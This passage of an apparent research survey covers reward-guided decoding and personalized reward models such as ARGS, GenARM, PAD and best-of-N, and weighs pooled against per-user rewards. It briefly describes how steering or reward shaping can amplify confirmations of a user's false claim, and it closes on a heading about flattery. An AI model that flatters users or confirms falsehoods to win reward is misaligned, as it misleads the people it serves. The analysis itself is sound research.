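Using the average reward can give a very different result from the exact calculation. Suppose every continuation after "Briefly" has a reward of 1, while half of those after "In" have a reward of 3 and the other half −1. The average is 1 in both cases, so controlled decoding gives both tokens the same multiplier. At β = 1, the exact multiplier is 2.7 for "Briefly" and 10.2 for "In", because the exponential function gives high-reward continuations much more weight than low-reward ones. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (2025) scores unfinished text by its best possible continuation, which overestimates the multiplier for "In" as 20.

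Mudgal and colleagues chose the average because it is the exact solution to a slightly different problem, in which the system is penalized at each token for moving away from the base model. In practice, the quality of the estimates may matter more than the formula. Their scorers predicted only 63% of people's choices between finished responses, compared with 71% for an ordinary reward model, and token-by-token guidance hardly improved helpfulness and harmlessness.

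Xu, Sehwag and colleagues (2024), in *GenARM*, build the reward model differently. It has the same form as a language model, so it gives a probability π_r to every possible next token, and the reward of a response is the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities:

r(x, y) = log π_r(y₁ | x) + log π_r(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

Training still compares complete responses. But the probabilities must add up to 1 at every step, so in principle the rewards of complete responses determine the scores of all their parts, and the model can't assign the whole reward to the last token. Writing the reward as a log-probability doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent, because any reward can be turned into a log-probability by subtracting a constant for each prompt, which leaves all comparisons between responses unchanged.

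To generate each token, the system multiplies π_base by π_r raised to the power λ and rescales the results to add up to 1. This too only approximates the formula, because the system rescales at every token instead of once for the whole response. It is faster than ARGS because a single run of the reward model scores the entire vocabulary, whereas ARGS scores each candidate separately.

GPT-4 judged GenARM's responses better than those of ARGS 65% of the time and worse 26% of the time. It rated them about as good as those of a model fine-tuned on the same data, with 48% wins and 45% losses. A 7-billion-parameter reward model guiding a 70-billion-parameter base model closed more than 70% of the gap between the base model alone and a version fine-tuned on people's preferences. ARGS often produced gibberish in longer responses, as one would expect if its rewards for unfinished text are unreliable.

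### Choosing among finished answers

Best-of-N avoids having to score unfinished text. The base model writes N complete responses to the prompt, an ordinary reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the highest reward. This doesn't require token probabilities, so it works with any model that returns text.

Best-of-N has no λ, and its strength increases only slowly with N, the number of responses sampled. The distance from the base model, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is at most ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for 4 responses, 1.84 for 16 and 2.93 for 50. Best-of-N also uses only the order of the rewards, so if all of a user's weights were ten times larger, it would still choose the same response. It therefore doesn't steer harder for users whose choices happen to be more consistent, as token-level guidance can.

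Best-of-N can only return answers that the base model writes. If one in ten of the model's answers is the kind the user prefers, 16 attempts will include at least one 81% of the time. If only one in a thousand is, that falls to 1.6%. The same arithmetic applies to answers that agree with a false claim, if the reward favors agreement.

Results differ on whether best-of-N or token-level guidance works better. Xu and colleagues found that GenARM, a token-level method, did better than best-of-16. Rashid and colleagues found that best-of-10 reached an average reward of 0.17 on dialogue, while their own token-level method reached −0.88. Best-of-10 also did clearly better on a broader set of prompts. Their result is more persuasive because it goes against their own method, though a higher reward doesn't always mean a better answer.

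A compromise is to choose among pieces of a response. In the blockwise version of controlled decoding, the base model writes several continuations of up to 32 tokens, the system keeps the one with the highest value, and the model continues from there. When Mudgal and colleagues used response length as the reward, choosing among 6 continuations at a time worked as well as choosing among 50 complete responses. Blockwise selection also improved helpfulness and harmlessness much more than token-by-token guidance did, though less than best-of-N.

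### One guide for many users

The reward models described so far represent a single set of preferences. Training a separate one for every user is possible. *T-POP* (2025), for instance, describes a token-level guide that learns from one person's choices while the base model stays frozen. The alternative is to train one guide for everybody and change only the user weights. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *PAD*, do this with the same kind of product as in reward factorization, applied to the next token:

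r_p(s, a) = w_p · φ(s, a)

Here s is the prompt plus the text so far, a is a candidate for the next token, and w_p is the list of weights for a person with preferences p.

The features come from comparing two models. One is a language model in its original state, π_ref, and the other is a copy trained on preference data, π_θ. For each token,

φ(s, a) = log( π_θ(a | s) / π_ref(a | s) )

The logarithm of the ratio is 0.69 if training doubled a token's probability, −0.69 if training halved it, and zero if training left it unchanged. A token gets no reward merely for being good English, since both models assign it a high probability. PAD treats each model's log-probability as a list of values instead of a single number, so the ratio gives one value per feature. Because the training compares complete responses, the ratio estimates how much better or worse the whole response will be if it continues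 with this token.

The system then picks, from the base model's ten most probable tokens, the one with the highest value of

log π_base(a | s) + β · w_p · φ(s, a)

The same base model and guide can favor different tokens for users with different weights. Suppose the two features are brevity and technical depth. "Briefly" scores 1.4 and −0.6 on them, "In" scores −0.8 and 0.7, and "Well" scores zero on both. For a user with weights (0.8, 0.2), the rewards are 1 for "Briefly", −0.5 for "In" and 0 for "Well", as in the earlier table, and "Briefly" has the highest score at β = 1. For a user with weights (0.2, 0.8), the rewards are −0.2, 0.4 and 0. If the system drew tokens at random, this user would get "In" 58% of the time and "Briefly" 21%.

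Chen and colleagues justify this separation with successor features, an idea from reinforcement learning. Let ψ be the expected total of each feature over the rest of the response. The expected reward is then w_p · ψ, so a system that has learned ψ once can compute it for any user with one multiplication. This is exact only if the rest of the response is written the same way for everyone. Steering changes how the response continues, so the right ψ differs somewhat between users.

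A theorem limits the resulting loss for a user whose preferences the system has not handled before. Compared with ideal steering, the new user loses at most

H · φ_max · min_j ‖w_new − w_j‖

where H is the length of the response in tokens, φ_max is the largest possible size of the feature list for one token, and the last factor is the distance from the new user's weights to the nearest weights already handled. (The constant should probably be twice as large, as it is in the 2017 theorem that the proof adapts.) Take a response of 128 tokens, φ_max = 1, and a new user with weights (0.7, 0.3) whose nearest neighbor has (0.8, 0.2). The distance is 0.14 and the bound is 18, while the highest total reward possible is about 97. So the theorem supports the intuition that similar users can share a guide, but it promises little to anyone with unusual tastes. It also assumes that the system knows the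 new user's weights exactly.

In PAD's experiments, a component of the reward model predicted the weights from a short description, such as "expert and comprehensive", rather than from users' choices. The researchers first held the weights fixed and trained the features on about 225,000 examples from three datasets. They then froze the features and trained the component that predicts the weights. The base model and the model behind the guide were both 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models.

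The tests covered preferences for helpful, harmless and humorous answers. On one set of prompts, GPT-4 preferred PAD's responses to the unsteered model's 84% of the time on average. When the preference was instead written into the base model's prompt, the average was 78%. This compares a reward with in-context personalization unusually directly, because both started from a stated preference. The reward's advantage was modest, and most of it came from humor, where PAD beat the unsteered model 88% of the time and prompting did so 74% of the time. For helpfulness the figures were 74% and 70%, and for harmlessness 92% and 90%. On a second set of prompts, the averages were 80% and 75%.

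PAD also did better than prompting on all eight combinations of preferences it had not seen in training, such as expert, informative and creative. The same guide worked with four other base models without retraining, with average win rates between 75% and 85%. As with ARGS, too much guidance made the output worse, and the helpfulness and harmlessness scores fell once β passed a certain point.

The results for humor also show how token-level guidance differs from best-of-N. A reward model for humor gave the unsteered responses an average score of −0.92. Picking the best of ten responses raised the average only to −0.78, presumably because the base model rarely wrote anything funny, while guiding each token raised it to 0.82. Token-level guidance can lead the model step by step into text that it would hardly ever have written unguided. This makes it more useful for unusual tastes, but the base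 model's habits also offer less protection against a bad reward.

These preferences were all general descriptions, and the judges were GPT-4 and other reward models. PAD therefore shows that one guide can steer toward many preferences, but not that it can serve real people whose preferences it has to infer from their choices.

### Adding a reward for the context

The same machinery works for a context, such as the school that favors hints over solutions. The school's reward can come from teachers' choices or from a description, and the system can add it to the user's reward, together with a common reward for qualities that everyone should get:

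π(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β₀ r_common(x, y) + β_c r_context(x, y) + β_u r_user(x, y))

If all three rewards use the same features, adding them only requires adding three lists of weights, which takes almost no computation. If they are separate models, the system has to run each one. GenARM can combine rewards this way, but it needs one reward model per quality. *PARM* (2025) proposes a single reward model that takes the desired balance into account. According to *UniARM* (2026), PARM does this by blending sets of parameters inside the model.

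Suppose a pupil asks for help with an equation. The base model would give the full solution with probability 0.6 and a hint with probability 0.4. The pupil's reward is 2 for the solution and 0 for the hint. With this reward alone, at guidance strength β_u = 1, the solution's probability rises to 92%. If the school's reward adds 3 for the hint, the hint's probability rises to 64%. Doubling β_u then brings the solution's probability back up to 80%. When a system adds rewards, a strong enough user reward can outweigh the context's reward.

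A user's choices reflect qualities that everybody likes, such as accuracy, so a reward learned from them overlaps with the common reward. Adding the two rewards counts those qualities twice and leaves less influence for the user's particular tastes, unless the system has learned the user's reward as a difference from the common one.

Researchers have tested adding together rewards for general qualities, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. In Xu and colleagues' example, someone asks how to post a tweet that looks as if it came from the president. A model trained only for helpfulness explained how, and one trained only for harmlessness refused without offering anything useful. GenARM, with equal weights on both rewards, advised against impersonation and suggested a parody account. Mudgal and colleagues found that steering toward helpful and harmless responses also made them longer. Adding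 a penalty for length brought the length back to normal but lost some of the improvement. In both cases, changing the balance required no retraining. These tests did not combine a user's reward with a context's, so they provide little evidence about how often the two would conflict.

### Exaggerating a reward on purpose

Sometimes an accurate reward has little effect because the base model strongly favors a different response. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*, give the example of a base model that answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the neutral response at 2 and the left-leaning one at 1. At a guidance strength of 1, the system still gives the left-leaning response 77% of the time. If the system uses values of 3 and 0 instead, the neutral response's share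 rises from 23% to 69%, and the user's average satisfaction, measured by the true values, rises from 1.23 to 1.69.

Wang and colleagues treat this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and anticipates how the other will respond. Here the first player chooses the reward, and the language model responds according to the steering formula. If rewards must lie between 0 and some maximum B, the best choice is to give B to every response that scores above a threshold for user satisfaction and 0 to every response below it. The threshold differs by prompt and equals the average satisfaction the user ends up with. The system estimates it from a sample of the base model's responses (ten in the experiments). In practice, the system uses a smooth curve instead of a sudden jump, because otherwise a tiny difference near the threshold could switch the reward between 0 and B.

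With ARGS, shaping raised the average reward in all four test settings, for example from 3.26 to 3.40 and from 2.97 to 3.29. GPT-4 rated responses with shaping as better than or equal to those without it about 67% of the time. Shaping took up 0.03 of the 14 seconds needed to generate a response. The tests used general reward models, not the preferences of individual users.

The method uses the same calculation whatever the user prefers. Suppose the base model corrects a false claim nine times out of ten, and a user values confirmation at 2 and correction at 1. Shaping then raises the share of confirmations from 23% to 69%. The method is meant to overcome the base model's tendencies, including its tendency to correct the user.

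### What guidance costs

*Unlocking Latent Personalization in LLMs* (2026) separates the time a system takes to adapt to a user before answering from the time it takes to write the answer. The main approaches differ in how much computation they do at each stage.

| Approach | Before the answer | While writing | Stored for each user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level guidance | Fit the user's weights occasionally | Run a second model at every token | A few to a few thousand numbers |
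| Best-of-N | Fit the user's weights occasionally | Write N responses and score them | A few to a few thousand numbers |
| Fine-tuned adapter | Train the adapter, then load it | Little or nothing for one user, more when many share a machine | Often tens of megabytes |
| In-context personalization | Process the profile with each question | No second model | Text |

Token-level guidance roughly doubled the time and memory needed to generate text in PAD's tests. Generating a set of responses took 120 seconds with the base model alone, 256 seconds with guidance and 1,250 seconds with best-of-10. Memory use rose from 17 to 34 gigabytes because the guide was as large as the base model. Smaller guides need less computation. Rashid and colleagues calculated that scoring ten candidates per token added 47% to the computation when the reward model was about a twentieth of the base model's size, while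 best-of-10 always added 900%.

The scoring method affects speed as much as the size does. On one graphics processor, generating 128 tokens took 7.3 seconds with GenARM, 7.7 with ARGS, and 131 with Transfer-Q, which generates a 20-token continuation for each candidate before choosing.

Best-of-N spends nearly all its computing time generating responses. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), which trains a separate reward model for each user, measured 1.5 seconds to generate a response and 2.3 milliseconds to score one. At that rate, thirty responses would take 45 seconds to generate one after another and 0.07 seconds to score. Generating them in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation, and the user still sees nothing until all of them are complete. However, the candidates don't depend on the user, so one pool can serve everyone who asks the same question. With shared features,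 the system also needs to run the reward model only once per response.

Fine-tuning shifts the extra computation from generation to training. *Test-Time Personalization* found that its reward models trained 3.1 times faster per example than adapters for the language model. Training also needs far more memory than running the model. For one small model, *Energy- and Memory-Efficient PEFT Methods for Personalized On-Device SLMs on Consumer GPUs* (2026) reports 16.5 gigabytes for training an adapter and 3.7 for running the model on the same task. An adapter adds no delay once the system has merged it into the model's weights. Training briefly for each response does add delay. In *Learning to Adapt Cross-Domain Preferences via Meta-LoRA for LLM Personalization* (2026), adapting to five examples raised the time per response from 2.45 to 3.20 seconds.

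Merging suits a model that serves one person. A company that serves many people from one copy of the model has to keep their adapters separate, which slows the whole system. *PreFT* (2026) measured this slowdown with up to 512 adapters on a 70-billion-parameter model, and found that applying the adapters only while the model processed the prompt nearly doubled the output per second. Token-level guides probably slow the system too, because they also run at every token. In-context personalization adds computation mostly before the first token, but as *Understanding LoRA as Knowledge Memory* (2026) points out, the model has to process a long context again for every question.

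The clearest advantage of rewards is that they take up little storage. Thirty user weights at four bytes each take up 120 bytes, so a million users need 120 megabytes. PAD's 4,096 weights take up about 16 kilobytes per user. A modest adapter (rank 8, in all layers) for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model has about 21 million weights. At two bytes each, that is 42 megabytes per user, or 42 terabytes for a million users. The guide takes up gigabytes, but all users share it.

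These drawbacks don't rule out commercial use, but it is not established whether any developer uses a separate reward guide for each user in a product. An outside company could add best-of-N to almost any model. Token-level guidance requires the base model's token probabilities at every step, so in practice it is available mainly to the company that runs the model and to people who run models with downloadable weights themselves.

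## Do separate rewards serve people with different preferences better?

Separate rewards serve people better than a pooled reward only if the benefit of knowing more about each user outweighs the errors the system makes when it learns from a few choices.

Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, argues that developers should switch from pooled to personalized rewards. The position paper raises three objections to pooling: averaging suppresses minority preferences, the people who rate answers don't represent the people who use the models, and a model shared by billions may make opinion more uniform.

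### Does pooling suppress minorities?

In Gârbacea's example, 60% of raters prefer direct answers and 40% prefer answers with careful caveats. A model trained on the pooled choices will favor directness and suit the 40% badly, and the problem gets worse as the guidance strength, β, increases. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 60–40 split corresponds to a reward gap of 0.41. If the base model writes both kinds of answer equally often, the steered model writes direct answers 60% of the time at β = 1, 88% at β = 5 and 98% at β = 10.

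Gârbacea adds that the losses accumulate over several preferences. Suppose raters split 60–40 on each of formality, detail and tone, and the three preferences are independent. Only 22% of users are then in the majority on all three, so a model that always follows the majority goes against at least one preference of the other 78%.

With more than two possible answers, however, a pooled reward doesn't always follow the majority. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) cites a proof that, if the reward can take any form, it ranks responses as the Borda count does. This voting rule in effect compares each option with every other, and scores it by the average share of people who prefer it. Suppose 60% of raters like a plain answer best, one with a single caveat second and one with many caveats least. The other 40% like the single caveat best, many caveats second and the plain answer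 least. The plain answer is preferred to each alternative by 60% of raters, so it scores 60%. The single caveat is preferred to the plain answer by 40% of raters and to many caveats by all of them, so it scores 70% and gets the highest reward.

Here the minority gets its favorite and the majority gets its second choice. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the Borda count as favoring consensus options and smoothing over sharp disagreement. Gârbacea's first objection is therefore strongest for either-or preferences, such as formal or casual, and weaker where most people would accept a compromise.

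### How far Arrow's theorem applies

Critics of pooled rewards often cite a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in the early 1950s. The theorem covers rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. Suppose such a rule works for any set of individual rankings, always produces a consistent order, puts A above B whenever everyone does, and orders A and B based only on how people rank those two. Arrow proved that the rule must then copy one person's ranking, which makes that person a "dictator". *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) applies the theorem directly to RLHF.

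In the example with the caveats, a pooled reward breaks one of these conditions. If raters compare only the plain answer and the answer with one caveat, the plain answer wins 60–40. Adding the answer with many caveats puts the answer with one caveat first, although no rater has changed their mind about the original two. Developers can therefore affect which answer wins by choosing which responses raters compare.

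Preference data differ from an election in ways that matter for Arrow's theorem. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, point out that voters rank a fixed list of candidates, while each rater sees a few pairs from an unlimited range of responses. A reward model also has to score responses that no rater has seen. Dai and Fleisig call it naive to conclude from the theorem that systems can't rely on direct input from the public.

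There are also ways around the theorem. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) mentions a large literature on weakening Arrow's conditions, and *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) notes that theorists have replaced rankings with numbers. Rewards are numbers too, but those in a Bradley–Terry model come from choices, which are weak evidence of how much a person cares. Adding one person's rewards to another's still requires an assumption about whose preferences are stronger.

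Gârbacea concedes that the theorem's formal conditions don't carry over and uses it only to motivate a broader claim, that no way of combining conflicting preferences is neutral between values. The claim is reasonable, but we can't tell from it how much anyone loses.

A more direct argument for personal rewards comes from preferences that run in a circle. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) gives an example with three responses. Two thirds of people prefer the first to the second, two thirds prefer the second to the third, and two thirds prefer the third to the first. Three users could produce this pattern if they ranked the responses 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2. To match a two-thirds preference, a reward has to fall by 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) at each step. Three steps lead back to the first response, whose reward would then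 have to be 2.08 lower than itself, which is impossible. The best-fitting pooled reward rates all three responses equally and predicts a 50–50 split for each pair. Each user's own ranking is consistent, so three separate rewards can fit all of them.

Dong and colleagues also prove that describing the responses in more detail does not solve this problem. A reward model that can tell more responses apart loses less information, but it also encounters more circular preferences. In their experiments on preferences about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers, among others, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

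### Unrepresentative raters and uniform opinions

Gârbacea's second objection is that preference data come mostly from English-speaking, Western and educated people. Models tend to describe a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) likewise argues that a model trained on the pooled choices of contractors who label data follows an implicit rule for combining those choices, not the preferences of society.

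This is a good reason to recruit other raters, as PRISM did in 75 countries. It is a weaker reason to give each user a separate reward, because reward factorization also learns its features from the raters. A user from a culture missing from the data would get personal weights on features learned from other people.

The third objection is that shared models reduce the diversity of perspectives in public discourse, but the position paper offers no experiment of its own to support this. The pooled reward is only one possible cause. Even with personal rewards, users would still share the base model and the text it was trained on, which could also reduce diversity.

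Gârbacea calls personalization a "Pareto improvement", meaning that some people gain and nobody loses, and cites gains of 15–30% on LaMP, a collection of personalized writing tasks. But LaMP's method retrieves the user's earlier writing and adds it to the prompt, so its gains are evidence for in-context personalization and don't show whether personal rewards can do the same. The most thorough test of personal rewards so far was discouraging.

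### From better predictions to better text

Most studies of personal rewards measure how many of a user's choices the reward predicts, on the assumption that better predictions lead to better text. In *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on six personalization methods: LoRe, PReF, VPL, PAL, a separate small neural network for each user (MPU), and a personalized form of direct preference optimization. They compared these with ordinary pooled rewards, GenARM trained on everyone's choices, and examples of the user's choices in the prompt. Where a method allowed it, they used ARGS to steer the base model token by token with the reward.

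They also measured policy accuracy, which falls between predicting choices and writing text. For each response in a pair, the system adds up the base model's log-probabilities and the weighted rewards over all tokens, as it would during generation. Policy accuracy is the share of pairs in which the user's preferred response gets the higher total.

For TLDR, a dataset of Reddit summaries, the training data were about 2,100 choices from each of 10 people, and the test data were 100 choices from each of 31 others. LoRe predicted 83% of the new users' choices, and its policy accuracy was 81% with base models of all three sizes, compared with 62–65% for the base model alone. MPU predicted 77% of choices, but its policy accuracy was only 50–55%, lower than the base model's without guidance.

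Rezk and colleagues measured the overall relationship with Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two measures rank the methods in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It was 0.31 for the smallest base model and 0.08 and 0.09 for the larger ones. At 0.08, the method that predicts choices better also guides better in about 54% of pairs, hardly more often than a coin toss. (By the formulas in the paper, the unguided score is an average per token while the guided score is a sum. Guided scores therefore depend more on length, which may account for some of the poor results.)

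On PRISM, the pooled reward predicted 77.9% of new users' choices and the personal rewards between 52.8% and 74.3%, even though PRISM's value-laden conversations should suit personal rewards well. These figures rest on a single test choice from each of 139 people, so each could easily be off by several points. Across all of these users' test choices, the pooled reward predicted 64.5% correctly and PReF, the best personal method, 62.7%. Policy accuracy did not favor personal rewards either. It was between 64% and 66% for VPL, depending on the base model, and 64.5% for the pooled reward.

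These results are hard to reconcile with the large gains reported for LoRe and PReF on PRISM. For PReF, Rezk and colleagues attribute the difference to the data. PReF's version of PRISM contains judgments by exactly 50 simulated users for every pair of responses, all produced by GPT-4o mini. In the real dataset, people had their own conversations and hardly ever judged the same pair, so a table of users against response pairs is nearly empty. That makes PReF's starting solution much less reliable. Rezk and colleagues also had to modify PReF to score one response at a time, which may have made it less accurate.

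LoRe's gains came from a formatting fault in its code. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found that the released code formatted preferred responses as ordinary text but left brackets and quotation marks around rejected ones, so the reward model could tell them apart by the brackets alone. It predicted about 98% of choices with the fault but about 59% once the fault was removed, no better than the unpersonalized reward model it was built on. LoRe's developers told Eldagla and colleagues that the fault had affected LoRe's published figures. The ten-point gain on PRISM is therefore not good evidence that four choices are enough to learn a person's taste.

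### When a reward judges its own work

Policy accuracy still compares only existing responses. To test newly generated text, Rezk and colleagues built Pref-LaMP, in which the system writes a title for a researcher's abstract and a program compares it with the title the researcher chose. Their main measure, ROUGE-1, scores how much the words in the two titles overlap, from 0 to 100. In training, the reward model learns to prefer each abstract's real title to the title of a paper on a similar topic.

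They also measured how often each reward scored the title it guided higher than an unguided one. The table shows the results for the largest base model, which has 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Choices predicted | Own reward rates guided title higher | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | – | – | 45.5 |
| Pooled reward | 85.0% | 99.9% | 46.0 |
| GenARM (pooled) | 83.9% | 99.8% | 45.2 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 73.7% | 46.0 |
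| PReF | 51.5% | 55.5% | 45.8 |
| VPL | 43.6% | 48.4% | 37.6 |
| Random examples in the prompt | – | – | 47.4 |
| Retrieved examples in the prompt | – | – | 48.9 |

GenARM improved nearly every title as measured by its own reward, yet its titles had slightly less in common with the real ones than titles written without guidance. Scoring text with the reward that guided it is circular, because guidance looks for text that the reward scores highly. If a reward wrongly favors titles with colons, the system will write more of them, and the same error will raise their scores. A high score shows that the system found what the reward favors, which may not be what the user likes. The 20% rise in reward that Khanov and colleagues reported for ARGS has the same weakness. Having a language model judge the text avoids this circularity, but the judge still only estimates what the user would say.

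The table also shows that personalizing the reward made little difference. LoRe's accuracy in predicting choices was 19 percentage points lower than the pooled reward's, but the titles generated with each scored the same. Across all methods and model sizes, ROUGE-1 had no positive correlation with prediction accuracy, policy accuracy, or the score a reward gave the titles it helped generate. Examples in the prompt helped more than any reward, particularly when the system retrieved the ones most relevant to the new abstract. Rezk and colleagues advise developers to use retrieved examples for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

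The order was different for smaller models. The base model with half a billion parameters scored 40.3 on its own, 41.4 with the best reward and 40.0 with retrieved examples. Larger models make better use of examples, and current assistants are far larger than any model in this test, so prompting might have an even greater advantage with them. But the comparison also became less fair to rewards as the base models grew, because the reward model stayed at half a billion parameters.

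Writing titles is also a narrow test of personalization. A title depends mostly on what the paper is about, which leaves little room for taste, and a good title can use different words from the author's. The pooled reward picked the real title 85% of the time without any information about the author, probably in large part because the real title fits the abstract better. The test provides little evidence about whether a reward could produce the tone or level of detail someone wants in a conversation. PAD, which steers toward stated traits such as humor, did slightly better than prompting in its developers' own tests.

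Finally, ARGS is a weak way to apply a reward, because ordinary reward models are unreliable on unfinished text. GenARM avoids this problem and did no better, but Rezk and colleagues trained it only on choices pooled across users. They left out best-of-N because they considered it too slow, but the most encouraging newer results all come from it.

### Choosing from a larger pool

*Test-Time Personalization* reports the best results so far for separate rewards. The study covered five writing tasks, including headlines and product reviews, and used the 20 or 30 people with the longest histories in each. The base model wrote 30 candidates per prompt, and a reward model trained for the individual user picked the best. These reward models learned from how closely candidates matched the person's past writing, not from choices between responses.

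Ordinary reward models failed at this. For paper titles, the pooled reward did no better than picking at random, and for 46% of prompts it tended to give worse candidates higher scores. Ordinary personal rewards were useless for a quarter of the people who wrote product reviews, because they gave nearly every candidate the same score.

The solution was to have each reward model predict a variance σ² along with the score μ, and to train it on this loss, where y is the true score:

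½ log σ² + (y − μ)² / (2σ²)

When a score is hard to predict, the model can raise σ², which makes the error count for less. The logarithm penalizes a larger σ², so the model can't do this for every example. The corrected rewards achieved between 51% and 84% of the improvement that a perfect choice among the 30 candidates would have brought. For product reviews, the prompt already included a description of the user and samples of their writing. On a scale from 0 to 1 for word overlap, a random candidate scored 0.259, the pooled reward's pick 0.263, the corrected personal reward's pick 0.337 and the best candidate 0.352.

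This method needs a lot of data from each person. For headlines, training on a tenth of each user's history raised the score only from about 0.128 to 0.130, while the full history raised it to 0.179. It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from personalization, because only the personal reward used the improved loss, and a pooled reward might have benefited from it too.

In *Rethinking Personalized Generation*, Ma, Zhang and Zhao (2026) found that a shared model can achieve much of this. In their factorized ranking model, the base model first converts the question, the user's profile and each candidate into lists of numbers. A small neural network with about 3 million parameters then uses these lists to score each candidate. The same network is used for everyone, and it was trained on candidates labeled by how closely they matched what users had actually written.

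On nine datasets, this network chose better among 64 candidates than four general reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The general models achieved at most 23% of the possible improvement, and less than 12% on eight of the datasets. A larger version of the network, with 30 million parameters, achieved between 12% and 66%. Using the network to guide individual tokens helped much less. On seven of the nine datasets, guided text was only about as good as the best of one to four candidates.

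Ma and colleagues also compared their shared network with LoRe, PReF, PAL and VPL on explanations of why a product or place would suit a particular person. VPL did about as well, and the other three did worse. When the researchers gave each user somebody else's personal weights or examples, the overlap score changed by at most 0.0008 for every trained method, so the part of the reward meant to be personal made almost no difference.

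Their explanation is that the base model wrote all the candidates with the user's profile in its prompt, so the answers were already personalized before any reward model scored them. The remaining task was to identify the candidate closest to something the user would write, which a shared reward model can learn to do. This doesn't refute *Test-Time Personalization*, whose users had much longer histories than the eight or fewer past interactions available here. Swapping that paper's reward models between users would show how much of the gain depends on matching each model to its user.

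### Real choices, but no personal gain

Short histories don't explain everything. Besides finding the fault in LoRe's code, Eldagla and colleagues tested whether personal weights help on PRISM and on Community Alignment, a dataset with 15,000 participants from five countries. Their method splits each user's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation:

w_u = w_shared + δ_u

Setting δ_u, the personal part of the reward, to zero for everyone gives a pooled reward, so the difference in accuracy between the two rewards shows what the personal part contributes. For 200 Community Alignment users with a median of 225 choices each, it added less than a tenth of a percentage point. It didn't help the 37 people with at least 250 choices either. For new users, fitting the personal part to five choices made predictions 1.2 points less accurate than using the shared weights alone,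 which contradicts Gârbacea's claim that nobody loses. On PRISM, the personal part gave no reliable gain.

A method that can't detect personal tastes would give the same result, so Eldagla and colleagues tested whether theirs could detect them. They created simulated users with opposing tastes, and each user's own weights predicted their choices about 40 points better than another user's weights did. They also added an artificial preference to the PRISM data, splitting people into two groups with opposite tastes. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore find strong differences between users, though it might miss weaker ones or any that its underlying reward model doesn't represent well.

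On Community Alignment, the shared weights correctly predicted about 3 percentage points more choices than the original reward model, including for people whose choices weren't used in the fitting. Learning from these participants improved the predictions in the same way for everyone.

### What the benchmarks measure

Many reported gains come from benchmarks without real users. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) describes three common ones. UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 simulate users who care about different dimensions of response quality. PersonalLLM simulates users by mixing existing reward models, which suits reward factorization particularly well.

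*Personalized RewardBench* is closer to real needs. It contains 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a list of points that this user wanted the answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that covered the points and one that avoided them. Human raters gave both kinds of answer high marks for accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, averaging between 4.3 and 5 out of 5. For meeting the user's wishes, the answers that covered the points averaged about 4.9, and those that avoided them averaged about 1.5.

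Gemini 3 Flash itself was the best judge, picking the right answer 72–76% of the time depending on the subject, perhaps helped by having written both answers. Reward models trained for personalization scored between 49% and 68%. In two of the three subject areas, VPL and another personalized method beat a pooled reward with similar training by 6 to 10 points, but Skywork's ordinary 8-billion-parameter reward model did as well as they did or better. The benchmark has only one question per user, so the personalized methods had to be adapted for it, and it can't show how well they learn from a person's repeated choices.

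Adding the user's history to the reward model's input made its judgments worse. The judgments recovered, and often improved, when another model first turned the history into a list of what the user probably wanted. Part of the difficulty seems to be working out how a user's history bears on the present question.

Across six reward models, the benchmark's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with best-of-16 results. That is higher than the 0.09 of two older benchmarks, but the correlation is too weak, and six models are too few, to justify choosing a reward by its benchmark score. The benchmark's developers nevertheless describe its scores as a faithful guide to how well a reward will steer a model.

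### Which preferences have been shown to benefit?

The evidence that separate rewards help is strongest for style. Rezk and colleagues describe the preferences in the TLDR dataset as simple and stylistic. On that dataset, which records real people's judgments, LoRe correctly predicted 9 percentage points more of the new users' choices than the pooled reward did. However, only 31 new users were tested, and the tests of LoRe described earlier found much smaller gains on the same dataset. *Test-Time Personalization* also provides evidence that a reward can identify text resembling a person's own writing if it has a long history to learn from. Volunteers who tried PReF preferred its adapted answers too, but nobody recorded whether style, length or substance was the reason.

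For length and format, the gains come mainly from simulated users, which researchers had designed to have such preferences. In Community Alignment, the number of words predicted people's choices only 51% of the time. Personal weights didn't help, though they should have if people who like long answers and people who like short ones were cancelling each other out.

No study here shows that separate rewards learned from real people's choices reliably serve their differing values better. PRISM and Community Alignment are the datasets most likely to reveal such a gain, but on both, the pooled reward did at least as well once researchers used the real data and fixed the fault in LoRe's code. PAD can steer toward harmlessness, but its users state that preference, so the system doesn't have to infer it. People do differ in their values, so the more likely explanation for the missing gain is that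 a choice between two chatbot answers reveals little about them, or that current reward models fail to learn what it does reveal.

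## Why might a user's own reward favor flattery?

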